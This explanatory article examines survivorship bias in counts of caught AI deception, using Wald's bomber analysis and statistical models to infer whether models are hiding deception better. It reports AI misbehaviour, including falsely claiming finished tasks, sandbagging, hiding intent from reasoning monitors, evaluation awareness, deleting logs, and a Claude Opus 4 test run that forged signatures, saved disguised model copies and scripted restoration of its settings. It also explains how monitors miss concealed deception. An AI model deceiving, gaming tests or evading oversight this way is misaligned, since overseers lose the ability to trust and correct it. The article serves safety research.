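# Survivorship Bias and the Sophistication of Caught AI Deception

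## Caught AI deception and the cases nobody sees

AI deception is behaviour by which an AI system gives people or other computer systems a false belief. Researchers count episodes of it in laboratory tests and in ordinary use, and compare the counts across generations of models. These counts include only the deceptions somebody found, so a lower count for a newer model may mean either that it deceives less or that it has become better at escaping notice.

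The general problem is survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that passed through a filter as if they represented all cases. One proposal for getting around it starts with the deceptions that people still catch. The idea is that if models are getting better at hiding, these deceptions should be more elaborate than earlier ones and should have come closer to escaping detection. Whether this inference holds depends on what counts as deception, who was looking, and what their methods missed.

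### Terms

A deception attempt is an episode in which an AI system acts to give people or other systems a false belief, whether or not anyone notices. Most examples are mundane. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) lists pretending to have finished a task among the most common failures. For example, a user asks ChatGPT to improve some code, and it falsely reports that it succeeded. The definition doesn't require consciousness or malice. It excludes honest mistakes, such as getting a date wrong, because the model misinforms its user without acting to mislead. However, a transcript won't always show whether the model made a mistake or attempted to deceive.

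Scheming is a narrower idea, which Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) define in *Scheming in the wild* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Goals are "misaligned" if they differ from the intentions or interests of the system's developers or deployers, and the pursuit is "covert" if the system hides its activities, objectives or capabilities from humans. One example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test because a high score would make its developers less likely to deploy it. An agent that openly ignores an instruction is misaligned but not scheming.

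Many deception attempts are not scheming. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the bad behaviour of current models to the pursuit of apparent task success. On this account, the behaviour comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training, rather than from a coherent hidden goal or an intention to sabotage. Because motives are hard to observe, OpenAI counted "covert actions", the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information, as a proxy for scheming.

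Concealment is how well an attempt at deception avoids detection. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Concealment is different from how elaborate the attempt is. If two coding agents falsely report that a program passed its tests, and one leaves the log of failures in the project folder while the other deletes it, their lies are equally simple but the second is better concealed. An elaborate lie can also be poorly concealed, as when an agent builds an intricate story around a fact that anyone could look up in a minute.

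A caught case is a deception attempt that some detector found and someone recorded. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected such cases from screenshots on X, where users add captions. One caption they quote reads "Opus lies to Gemini because it's refusing to transcribe a video". If a user had noticed the same lie but not posted it, there would have been no case to count.

### How deceptions come to light

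A detector is any means by which an attempt comes to light. There are five main kinds.

- Review of outputs: a person or a second model reads the answer, the code or the log of actions. Reviewers miss whatever looks like good work. OpenAI compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks, and who from the outside seems as lawful as an honest colleague and more effective.
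- Monitoring of written reasoning: many models write out intermediate steps, their "chain of thought", before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for an intention to mislead. It misses plans that the model never writes down. OpenAI adds that the method works only while training puts no pressure on what the reasoning contains, because a model under such pressure may stop expressing its thinking freely.
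- Staged tests: CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington policy institute, describes the usual set-up. Researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then introduce competing instructions, a threat of shutdown or an opportunity to evade oversight. Such a test misses deception by a model that recognises the test and behaves well for its duration, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.
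- Users' reports: people who catch a model lying post the exchange or complain to the developer. This detector misses every lie that the user believed. Databases that draw on news stories add a filter of their own, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, since journalists favour novel, emotive or visibly harmful events over technical ones.
- Interpretability: researchers read a model's internal activity while it works, looking for patterns that accompany deception. They miss patterns that nobody has yet identified, and outsiders often have no access to the internals at all.

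A staged test has a known number of runs, so testers can report how often deception occurred. Users' reports come with no such total, and a rise in them may reflect more use of AI or more interest in posting about it. Other things being equal, reviewers, monitors and users are also more likely to miss deceptions that are better hidden, so any collection of caught cases is a skewed sample. The standard example of reasoning from such a sample comes from the Second World War.

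### Wald and the missing aircraft

In the popular story, the American military notices in 1943 that bombers return from combat with many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so it plans to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, tells the generals to armour the engines, because planes hit there did not return.

Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared this story with the surviving documents and found very little evidence for its best parts. Wald wrote eight highly technical memoranda on the subject, and none contains advice to the military on where to put armour. Five deal with the probability that an aircraft survives a given number of hits, and only one deals with the vulnerability of different parts of the aircraft. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the familiar picture of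 a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, not Wald. Moll made it around 2005 and showed it in talks at web conferences.

Casselman softened his verdict in a postscript after a reader pointed him to a note by W. Allen Wallis, a leading member of the group. Wallis wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald devised ways to estimate each part's vulnerability by assuming that hits in combat fell evenly over the aircraft. So the statistical insight was Wald's, but no documents support the scene with the generals. CNA, the research centre that issued the memoranda in 1980, says that nobody had published them externally before, although analysts had used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars. In 1984, Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego published a more readable account of the mathematics in the *Journal of the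 American Statistical Association*.

The memorandum on parts of the aircraft contains a worked example with invented data. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, supposes that 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of those that return, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Let q be the chance that a plane survives any single hit, and suppose for simplicity that earlier hits do not weaken it. Then the planes that come back with two hits are a fraction q² of all the planes that took two hits, and dividing by q² recovers the full number, including the lost ones. If a₁, a₂ and so on stand for the proportions of the whole mission that return with one hit, two hits and so on, and a₀ for the proportion that return with none, the recovered groups must add up to everything that took a hit:

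a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + a₄/q⁴ = 1 − a₀

The solution is q = 0.85, so a single hit brings down a plane 15% of the time. Wald then compared each part's share of the hits on returning planes with its share of the surface area, which is the share of hits it would have received if the shots fell evenly. Dividing the first share by the second and multiplying by q gives the chance of surviving a hit on that part.

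| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The fuselage shows twice as many hits as the engines (78 against 39) and is far less vulnerable. This calculation depends on where the shots fell, which Wald could not learn from the returning planes. To prove that this information was needed, he considered a plane with two areas, where every hit on the returning planes lies in the first. The enemy may never hit the second area, or a hit there may always bring the plane down, and no amount of data from returning planes can distinguish between the two. Wald proposed taking the distribution of hits from knowledge of how the guns scatter their fire, or establishing it by experiment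 with dummy bullets.

He was just as careful with his other assumptions. When he allowed later hits to be more dangerous than earlier ones, he gave ranges instead of single figures. Fe (2022), in *Gone with the Planes*, sees this as an early form of what econometricians now call partial identification. When the data cannot determine a quantity exactly, the analyst states the range it must lie in and the assumptions that set that range.

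Researchers who study AI deception have a sample of attempts that failed because someone exposed them. The attempts that succeeded are the survivors, and nobody sees them. Wald had the opposite sample, since he could examine the aircraft that survived but not those that were lost. Good concealment will be scarce among caught cases because it works, just as engine damage was scarce on returning planes because it was deadly.

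Suppose models make 100 deception attempts, 80 crude and 20 careful, and detectors catch half of the crude ones and one in twenty of the careful ones. Researchers would then have 40 crude cases and 1 careful case to study, so careful attempts would make up about 2% of the known cases even though they were 20% of all attempts.

Wald knew that 41 planes were missing because he knew that 400 had left, but nobody has a corresponding list of AI deception attempts. Even in a staged test with a known number of runs, a run that looks honest may contain a deception that worked. The models and the detectors also change from one count to the next.

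### Two readings of a falling count

The expected number of caught cases is the number of attempts multiplied by the detection probability, which is the chance that the detectors in use find a given attempt. Suppose a developer records 100 cases in one year and 50 in the next. If there were 1,000 attempts in the first year, the detectors found a tenth of them. In the second year, there could have been 500 attempts with the same detection probability, 1,000 attempts of which a twentieth were found, or twice as many attempts as the year before, of which a fortieth were found. The count alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. Weaker detectors would also lower the count without any change in the models, but the dispute is mostly about whether the models have become better aligned, meaning that they behave more as their developers intend, or better at hiding deception.

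Some observers lean towards the view that alignment has improved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned "across multiple measures" as they have become more capable, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, took a similar view in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He treats the high rates of deception in OpenAI's o1, the frequent lies of its successor o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to cheat on coding tests as warning signs from early models with heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward). He argues that alignment now "increasingly looks solvable".

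Others stress that models may be getting better at hiding. OpenAI writes that a measure against scheming may truly eliminate it or may only teach the model to conceal it better, and that "both outcomes look the same from the outside". It compares the second outcome to a person who is punished for cheating and learns to be careful rather than honest. It also expects stronger models to be better at scheming, so when capability is rising, a fall in the count is harder to interpret as a fall in scheming. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a related point from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that once systems become more powerful than humans, they have a radically wider range of possible actions, including hiding what they do. Amodei is describing a future threshold, while OpenAI is describing an ambiguity in the evidence. Neither claims to have shown that concealment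 explains the lower rates in today's models.

In OpenAI's staged tests, o3's rate of covert actions dropped from 13% to 0.4% after training against scheming. But the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X rose from 65 in the first month of their study to 319 in the last. It therefore makes sense to speak of "remaining" cases only where the count or rate has fallen.

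## The argument that caught cases should become more elaborate

OpenAI tested its anti-scheming training with Apollo Research, which builds evaluations for deceptive behaviour. Less visible scheming may only mean that models are hiding it better, so Apollo Research advises testing such training under harder conditions: on tasks very different from the training tasks, on models that can tell when someone is testing them, and on models that already had misaligned goals.

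The argument about caught cases concerns the deception that remains after training. OpenAI calls the failures that remained in its staged tests "rare but serious". In a separate test based on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, the same training only cut the rate of deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. The remaining deceptions should resemble the earlier ones if the training made the models uniformly more honest, but they should be more elaborate if it made the models better at hiding deception.

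### The four premises

The sophistication of a deception attempt is how much planning, tailoring to the overseer and upkeep of a false account it shows. Scorers sort caught cases into tiers, which are steps on an ordered scale of sophistication. The share of cases in each tier is the mix of caught cases. The argument has four premises:

1. When models get better at concealment, their attempts move from crude to elaborate.
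2. The detectors stay the same, and they catch crude attempts more often than elaborate ones.
3. The detectors still catch some of the elaborate attempts.
4. The people who score the caught cases can recognise elaboration.

On this argument, as the number of caught cases falls, a larger share of them is in the higher tiers of sophistication. Most of the cases the detectors used to find were crude. When models replace crude attempts with elaborate ones, the detectors lose many crude cases and gain a few elaborate ones.

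### An example with four tiers

Suppose that deception attempts fall into four tiers, from a bare false claim in tier 1 to a carefully planned deception kept up over many steps in tier 4. Models attempt 1,000 deceptions in each of two periods, and concealment improves between them. All the numbers are invented.

| Tier | Detection probability | Attempts, period 1 | Caught, period 1 | Attempts, period 2 | Caught, period 2 |
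|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 600 | 480 | 200 | 160 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 90 | 9 | 350 | 35 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 609 | 1,000 | 315 |
| Mean tier | | 1.51 | 1.23 | 2.45 | 1.60 |

The number of caught cases almost halves, although the models deceive as often as before. Among the caught cases, the mean tier rises from 1.23 to 1.60, the share in tier 1 falls from 79% to 51%, and the share in tier 3 grows from about 1.5% to 11%.

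Now suppose that concealment has not changed and the models deceive less, by the same proportion in every tier (a uniform alignment gain). If they make 517 attempts in period 2, divided among the four tiers in the same proportions as in period 1, there are about 310, 155, 47 and 5 attempts in the tiers. The detectors catch about 248, 62, 5 and none of these. The total caught is again 315, but the mean tier of the caught cases stays at 1.23.

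An observer who only counts cases can't distinguish these two outcomes, but one who sorts them into tiers can, because tier 3 has 35 cases after the improvement in concealment and about 5 after the uniform alignment gain. This test requires less outside knowledge than Wald's method did. Wald had to learn from another source where the enemy's shots fell, but this test works without knowing the detection probabilities, as long as they are the same in both periods.

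The comparison needs enough cases. With 609 cases in one period and 315 in the other, the difference in mean tier is about nine times its standard error (how much it would typically vary by chance). If each period had 22 cases and kept its mix of tiers, the difference would be only about twice its standard error.

### Why caught cases can be clumsy and still improve

In both periods of the example, the caught cases are clumsier on average than the attempts as a whole, with a mean tier of 1.23 against 1.51 in period 1 and 1.60 against 2.45 in period 2. This seems to count against the argument, because if detectors mostly catch clumsy attempts, caught cases should look clumsy however good the models become.

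The apparent paradox comes from confusing a comparison within one period with a comparison between periods. Within one period, detectors miss the better attempts, so the caught cases are less elaborate on average than attempts as a whole. If attempts become more elaborate in a later period, the cases caught by the same detectors can become more elaborate too.

The same thing happens with old skulls. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, discusses skulls from ancient graves in Africa. Researchers wanted the average skull capacity of the original population, but they could measure capacity only on unbroken skulls. They estimated the capacity of broken ones from whatever length, breadth or height they could still measure. In at least two series, the broken skulls were larger on average, which suggests that large skulls broke more easily. The average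 of the unbroken skulls was therefore too low for the population as a whole.

Suppose archaeologists then open a second cemetery where large skulls were more common, but skulls of any given size were as likely to break as in the first. The average size of the whole skulls found there would also be too low for that population, but they would generally be larger than the whole skulls from the first cemetery. This comparison works only if preservation was equally good in both. Rao notes that breakage depends on how long and how deep the skulls lay buried, so cemeteries of different ages might not be comparable.

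The filter can also be pictured as a set of ceilings, each marking the highest tier a reviewer can recognise. Jauch, Barrientos and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture representations for likelihood ratio ordered distributions*, prove that under a condition explained in the next part, one distribution is equivalent to another with its top cut off at randomly chosen points. The detection probabilities in the example have this form. Of every 100 attempts, 40 might meet a reviewer who can recognise only tier 1, 30 a reviewer who can recognise tiers 1 and 2, 10 a reviewer who can recognise tiers 1 to 3, and 20 no reviewer at all. Reviewers would then catch 80% of tier 1 attempts, 40% of tier 2 attempts and 10% of tier 3 attempts.

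Each ceiling excludes the best attempts, so the caught cases are clumsier than the attempts as a whole in every period. But if the ceiling is above tier 1, the caught cases still become more elaborate in period 2. When reviewers can recognise tiers 1 and 2, tier 2 rises from a third of the cases they catch in period 1 to 60% in period 2. When they can recognise tiers 1 to 3, tier 3 rises from 9% to 41%. Reviewers who recognise only tier 1 see no change, because every case they catch is tier 1.

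The caught cases do understate how much the models have changed. The mean tier rises by 0.94 among all attempts but by only 0.38 among caught cases, because many of the new attempts are in tiers where the detectors rarely or never succeed.

### The likelihood-ratio condition

Rao gives a general formula for data that pass through a filter of this kind. The statistician R. A. Fisher studied special cases in 1934, and Rao put the idea in general form in the 1960s under the name "weighted distributions". Let p(x) be the share of attempts in tier x, and w(x) the probability that detectors catch an attempt in that tier. The share of caught cases in tier x is then

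c(x) = w(x) p(x) / W

where W is the sum of w(x) p(x) over all the tiers, which is the fraction of all attempts that the detectors catch. In other words, the caught density is proportional to the attempt density times the detection probability. Dividing by W makes the shares add up to one. In period 1 of the example, W is 0.609, and the share of tier 1 among the caught cases is 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.609, or 79%.

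Write this formula once for each period, with the same w(x) in both because the detectors have not changed, and divide one by the other:

c₂(x) / c₁(x) = [p₂(x) / p₁(x)] × [W₁ / W₂]

The detection probability cancels, leaving the ratio of the attempt densities multiplied by a number that is the same for every tier. In the example, that number is 0.609 / 0.315, or about 1.93.

| Tier | Ratio among attempts, period 2 to period 1 | Ratio among caught cases, period 2 to period 1 |
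|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 3.89 | 7.52 |
| 4 | 15.00 | no cases |

If the ratio among attempts rises from tier to tier, so does the ratio among caught cases, wherever there are caught cases to compare. Statisticians call this relation between two distributions the likelihood ratio order. Jauch and colleagues define one distribution as below another in this order if the ratio of its density to the other's never increases along the scale. The picture of ceilings depends on the same condition.

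To complete the proof, it is necessary to show that a rising ratio rules out a downward shift in the caught mix. The shares in each period add up to one, so the ratio of the caught shares can't be above one in every tier or below one in every tier. Since it never falls, there is a point on the scale below which it is at most one and above which it is at least one. Now choose any tier k and consider the share of caught cases at k or higher:

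- If k lies above the crossing point, every tier from k upwards has at least as large a share in period 2 as in period 1, so their combined share is at least as large.
- If k lies below it, every tier beneath k has at most as large a share in period 2, so the share left for k and the tiers above is again at least as large.

The share of caught cases at or above any tier therefore cannot fall, and neither can the mean tier. *Stochastic ordering of classical discrete distributions* (Klenke and Mattner, 2009) uses the same crossing-point argument in a more general proof.

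The caught mix "cannot shift downward", which is weaker than saying it must shift upward. The mix stays the same if the ratio is constant across all tiers where detectors catch anything. This happens with a uniform alignment gain, where the ratio of attempt shares is one in every tier. It can also happen when attempts move beyond detection entirely.

The cancellation works in the other direction too. If the detectors have not changed and the ratio among caught cases rises with sophistication, then the ratio among attempts must also rise over those tiers. This shows that the balance of attempts changed, but not why. For example, training that removes crude lies and leaves elaborate ones alone would raise the ratio even if concealment had not improved.

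Researchers can also measure the size of the change. In the example, the models made 600 tier 1 attempts and 300 tier 2 attempts in period 1, a ratio of 0.5 tier 2 attempts per tier 1 attempt. In period 2 the ratio was 1.5, three times as high. The ratio among caught cases also tripled, from 120/480 to 120/160. The mean tier of the caught cases understates the improvement, but this factor does not, because each tier's detection probability is the same in both periods. In practice the factor would be uncertain for higher tiers. Between tiers 2 and 3 it is 3.89, but that estimate depends on the nine tier 3 cases from period 1.

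For more than two model generations, the same check applies to a table with one row per generation and one column per tier. *On Stochastic Orders and Total Positivity* (2022) proves that the rows rise in the likelihood ratio order exactly when the table has a property called total positivity of order two. This property means that, for any two tiers, the higher tier's entry never shrinks relative to the lower tier's from one generation to any later one.

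### Why a higher average is not enough

A weaker assumption, that the average attempt has become more elaborate, still allows the caught cases to become cruder.

Period 1 had 600, 300, 90 and 10 attempts in tiers 1 to 4. If models improve 200 of the tier 2 attempts to tier 3 and change nothing else, the counts become 600, 100, 290 and 10, and the mean tier rises from 1.51 to 1.71. The same detectors now catch 480, 40, 29 and 0 of them, or 549 in all. The mean tier of the caught cases falls from 1.23 to 1.18, and tier 1's share of them rises from 79% to 87%, because the detectors catch 80 fewer tier 2 cases and only 20 more tier 3 cases. An observer who compared the caught cases before and after the change would see fewer cases and a lower average tier, and might conclude that concealment had not improved.

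The ratio of the new attempts to the old ones shows what went wrong. It is 1 in tier 1, a third in tier 2, 3.2 in tier 3 and 1 in tier 4, so it falls, rises and falls again instead of rising throughout. Klenke and Mattner set out three conditions of increasing strength that help to locate the problem:

- The average is higher.
- The share at or above every point on the scale is at least as high. Statisticians call this stochastic order, and it implies a higher or equal average but not the reverse.
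- The ratio of the densities rises along the scale. This is the likelihood ratio order, and it implies stochastic order but not the reverse.

The 200 improved attempts meet the condition on shares as well as the one on averages. The share of attempts in tier 2 or higher stayed at 40%, and the share in tier 3 or higher rose from 10% to 30%, but the average of the caught cases still fell.

Klenke and Mattner also give an equivalent form of the likelihood ratio order. One distribution is above another in this order exactly when it remains above in stochastic order after both are restricted to any part of the scale. The argument needs this stronger condition because detectors also remove attempts from parts of the scale, though usually not every attempt in a part. On a scale of separate tiers, it is enough to check the tiers two at a time. In the example with the 200 improved attempts, tiers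 1 and 2 fail this check because tier 2's share of their combined attempts fell from a third to a seventh. Tiers 3 and 4 also fail, but only the first failure affects the caught cases, because the detectors never catch anything in tier 4.

So the premise that attempts "move from crude to elaborate" has to be stronger than it sounds. Each tier must become more common, or at least no less common, relative to every tier below it. This is a reasonable assumption if a model's skill improves generally, but less so if the model masters one technique and remains clumsy at everything else.

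### How well the premises hold

The mathematics shows what follows from the four premises, but whether each one is true of a given set of models and detectors is an empirical question.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models deceive more elaborately. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on a set of tests from December 2024, and reports that the more capable ones schemed more proactively and rigorously. The most extreme example came from an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in a scenario about a company's policy on animal welfare. The model forged a binding commitment with fake signatures, drafted a false press release and saved copies of a model under disguised file names. It also wrote a program to restore its preferred settings if anyone changed them.

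But the plan would probably have failed even in this artificial setting, because the model had set up the automatic schedule incorrectly. The scheme was elaborate but poorly concealed. Apollo also warns that its tests don't separate what models can do from what they are inclined to do, so a model that schemes in 70% of runs isn't necessarily more capable of scheming than one that schemes in 30%.

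Concealment can also improve without extra elaboration, though better concealment may tend to bring more elaborate attempts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. A model that stops writing down its intention becomes harder to catch without planning more or adding detail to its false account.

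The premise about detectors is that they stay the same and that they catch crude attempts more often. The first part is essential, because without it the detection probabilities do not cancel. The second part is not needed for the shift in the mix. If the detectors caught half of the attempts in every tier, they would find 500 cases in each period of the four-tier example, and the mean tier would rise from 1.51 to 2.45. The second part explains why the number of cases falls as attempts become more elaborate, though the number falls only if the models don't deceive much more often. If they made 2,000 attempts in period 2 instead of 1,000, the detectors would catch 630, slightly more than in period 1, with the same upward shift in the mix.

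Elaborate attempts also may not always be harder to catch. The forged commitment, the press release and the hidden copies gave a reviewer several things to find, while a bare false claim leaves only one. Elaboration helps an attempt escape notice when it targets what the detectors check, but otherwise it may make the attempt easier to catch.

It is hard to keep the detectors constant. Apollo Research had to change its scenarios because newer models noticed flaws in them. In one scenario, the file that was supposed to contain a replacement model was far too small, and models concluded that the situation was implausible. In others, they noticed impossible dates. If testers leave such flaws in place, the test becomes less effective as models get better at spotting them, but repairing the flaws makes it a slightly different test.

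OpenAI found that training models against scheming also made them more aware of being tested. A model schemed more when researchers removed this awareness from its written reasoning, and less when they added it. The same test can therefore reveal less of a later model's behaviour.

Detectors may change even more outside repeated tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents went beyond their instructions. The institute had no purpose-built real-time monitoring for the evaluation. If testers add such monitoring after an incident, they may catch a different mix of cases in the next round, even with the same models.

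The premise that detectors still catch some elaborate attempts currently has the clearest support. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, catalogues incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its intended scope and used some deception, such as trying to conceal what it had done, but was still found out.

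This premise may not hold for long. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that time is running out to understand and prevent scheming. He fears that models are becoming aware of tests faster than the tests are improving.

The argument can still hold if the detectors miss some tiers entirely. If the detectors in the four-tier example never caught anything above tier 2, the mean tier of the caught cases would still rise, from 1.20 to 1.43. If they caught only tier 1, the mean would be 1.00 in both periods. The detectors need to catch cases in at least two tiers, and the mix of caught cases across those tiers has to change.

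Apollo Research calls its finding about more sophisticated scheming "qualitative" and presents it partly as a general impression from reading transcripts. Reviewers who judge this way can miss part of the deception. If a reviewer finds an agent's false claim that a program passed its tests but doesn't notice that the agent deleted a log to support the claim, the case looks cruder than it was. If scorers mistake half of the tier 2 and tier 3 cases in the example for tier 1, the mean tier rises from 1.11 to 1.30 instead of from 1.23 to 1.60. The shift is in the right direction but half as large. If scorers assigned tiers at random, the scores would show no shift.

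## Near-misses: deceptions that almost escaped notice

If concealment is improving, caught cases should become more elaborate and also come closer to escaping detection. A near-miss is a caught case that would have escaped if its concealment had been slightly better.

A coding agent that lies about its tests but leaves the log of failures in plain view is far from escaping notice. If the agent replaces the log with a forged one, and the reviewer notices only that the forgery's timestamp is a minute too early, the deception is a near-miss, because a correct timestamp would have been enough to hide it.

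A deception can come close to fooling a user who reads the output and still be far from escaping a monitor that reads the logs. METR judges that five of its 44 incidents could have fooled the user even on closer review, but that routine monitoring could catch all 44, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

### Harm, severity and sophistication

Safety engineers use "near miss" for an event that almost caused harm. The US National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) defines it as an act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not, whether through chance, prevention or mitigation. For *Updating Eindhoven*, Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024) consulted health workers, regulators and people from other high-risk industries, and found no clear agreement on the definition. In work on AI incidents, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for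 Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses near-miss reporting in its review of nine incident-reporting systems from safety-critical industries.

In this section, a near-miss is a deception that almost went undiscovered, whether or not it caused harm. If an agent deletes a database and almost persuades its user that the disk failed, the deception is a near-miss even though the harm is complete. Safety engineers use the term differently, and would record a near miss if a permission setting stopped an agent from deleting the database, even if the agent never tried to hide what it was doing.

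The severity of a deception is also different from how close it came to escaping notice, as data on fraud show. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their employers. The median expense fraud ran for 18 months before detection and cost $36,000, while the median case of tampering with cheques or payments ran for 13 months and cost $114,000. The two are related, though, because a fraud does more damage the longer it lasts. Median losses were $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years.

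A near-miss doesn't have to be sophisticated either, since both simple and elaborate deceptions can come close to escaping notice or fall far short. A one-line lie about a program that nobody plans to check may last until a colleague happens to run the tests, while a reviewer may immediately spot an invented email exchange because one email has a future date.

### A sharp threshold

A simple invented model shows how shortfall changes as concealment improves. In this model, each attempt has a concealment score, and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Detectors catch every attempt that scores below 2 and miss the rest. The shortfall of a caught attempt is 2 minus its score, and the attempt counts as a near-miss if its shortfall is less than 0.5.

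| Mean concealment of all attempts | Share caught | Mean concealment of caught cases | Average shortfall | Near-misses among caught cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | −0.06 | 2.06 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.63 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 6 | 0.003% | 1.77 | 0.23 | 89% |

These figures come from the formulas for a normal distribution with its top cut off. Let z be the threshold minus the mean of all attempts. The share caught is Φ(z), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, and the average shortfall is

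z + φ(z) / Φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. For a mean of 4, z is −2, φ(z) is 0.054 and Φ(z) is 0.0228, so the average shortfall is −2 + 2.37, or 0.37.

As the mean rises from 0 to 4, detectors catch far fewer attempts, and the share of caught cases that are near-misses grows from about one in 22 to almost three in four. If the models had deceived less, with no change in concealment, the count would also have fallen, but the average shortfall would have stayed at 2.06. In this model, the average shortfall can therefore be used to tell whether a falling count reflects less deception or better concealment, without judging how elaborate the cases are.

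An attempt that scores 2 or more escapes, so every caught case scores below 2. Each row of the table adds 2 to the true mean, but because of this limit, the mean of the caught cases rises by only 1.26, then 0.42, then 0.15. An observer who plotted only the caught cases would see the trend flatten and might conclude that models had almost stopped getting better at hiding, when they were improving as fast as before.

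Caught cases also provide little evidence near the ceiling. At a mean of 6, a million attempts would produce about 32 caught cases. Their average shortfall would be 0.23, compared with 0.37 at a mean of 4, a difference that a rough scoring scale might miss. Researchers would then struggle to distinguish a further improvement in concealment from a fall in the number of attempts.

### Detection that fades gradually

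Few real detectors have such a sharp cutoff. A reviewer who checks a random sample of files will sometimes find a well-hidden lie and miss one that is less well hidden. Suppose the probability of detection is e^(−kx), where x is the concealment score and k is how quickly the probability falls as x increases. If k is 1, each extra point of concealment cuts the chance of being caught to 37% of what it was.

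The distribution of caught cases is again proportional to the distribution of attempts multiplied by the detection probability. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the exponents add up to

−(x − μ)² / 2σ² − kx = −(x − (μ − kσ²))² / 2σ² + a constant

The right-hand side describes another bell curve with the same variance, centred on μ − kσ². The mean concealment of caught cases is therefore the true mean minus k times the variance. If the true mean rises by 2, so does the caught mean, which has no upper limit.

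This result is an approximation, because e^(−kx) is greater than 1 when x is negative, and no probability can be. A more realistic detector would catch every attempt that scores below 0 and fade exponentially above that point. The formula is then accurate only when few caught cases score below 0. With k and the variance both equal to 1, the results are:

| Mean concealment of all attempts | Share caught | Mean concealment of caught cases | Value from the formula | Average shortfall |
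|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | −0.34 | −1.00 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 21% | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 3.0% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Luck can be modeled as a threshold that varies between attempts. An attempt might need a score of 5 to escape an alert reviewer but only a 1 to escape a tired one. A caught case's shortfall is the threshold it faced minus its score. With exponential fading, caught cases at any given score above 0 have an average shortfall of 1/k. The overall average therefore settles at 1, even while concealment keeps improving.

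If detection has a sharp threshold, the shortfall shrinks as concealment improves, while the concealment of caught cases levels off. If detection fades exponentially, the concealment of caught cases keeps rising while the shortfall stays the same. Tracking only one measure could therefore miss a real improvement in concealment, so it is worth recording both. It also helps to know how detection fades in practice. Testers can estimate this by planting deceptions of known quality and counting how many the detectors find.

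### Signs that a case came close

Real cases don't come with concealment scores, so investigators have to judge how close a deception came to escaping notice by how many layers of review it passed, how long it lasted and how it was discovered.

A false report that passes an automated check and a human reviewer before an audit exposes it seems closer to escaping than one that fails the automated check, but the number of layers passed is only a rough measure because the layers are often not independent. Two monitors built on the same model may share blind spots, so a lie that gets past one will probably get past the other. Some layers may also not operate in practice. ACFE reports that more than half of the frauds in its survey occurred because controls were missing or someone overrode them. Adding a layer also creates near-misses even if the models don't change, because a fourth layer will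 catch deceptions that passed the first three and would previously have escaped.

Time to discovery is easier to record, but it also depends on the detector. In ACFE's survey, the median fraud had run for 24 months when the police told the organisation about it, and for 6 months when the organisation found it through surveillance or monitoring. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022), the median was 12 months at organisations with a fraud hotline and 18 months at those without one. The overall median fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 in 2022 and has not changed since. The fall could mean that fraudsters became worse at hiding their frauds or that organisations improved their detection.

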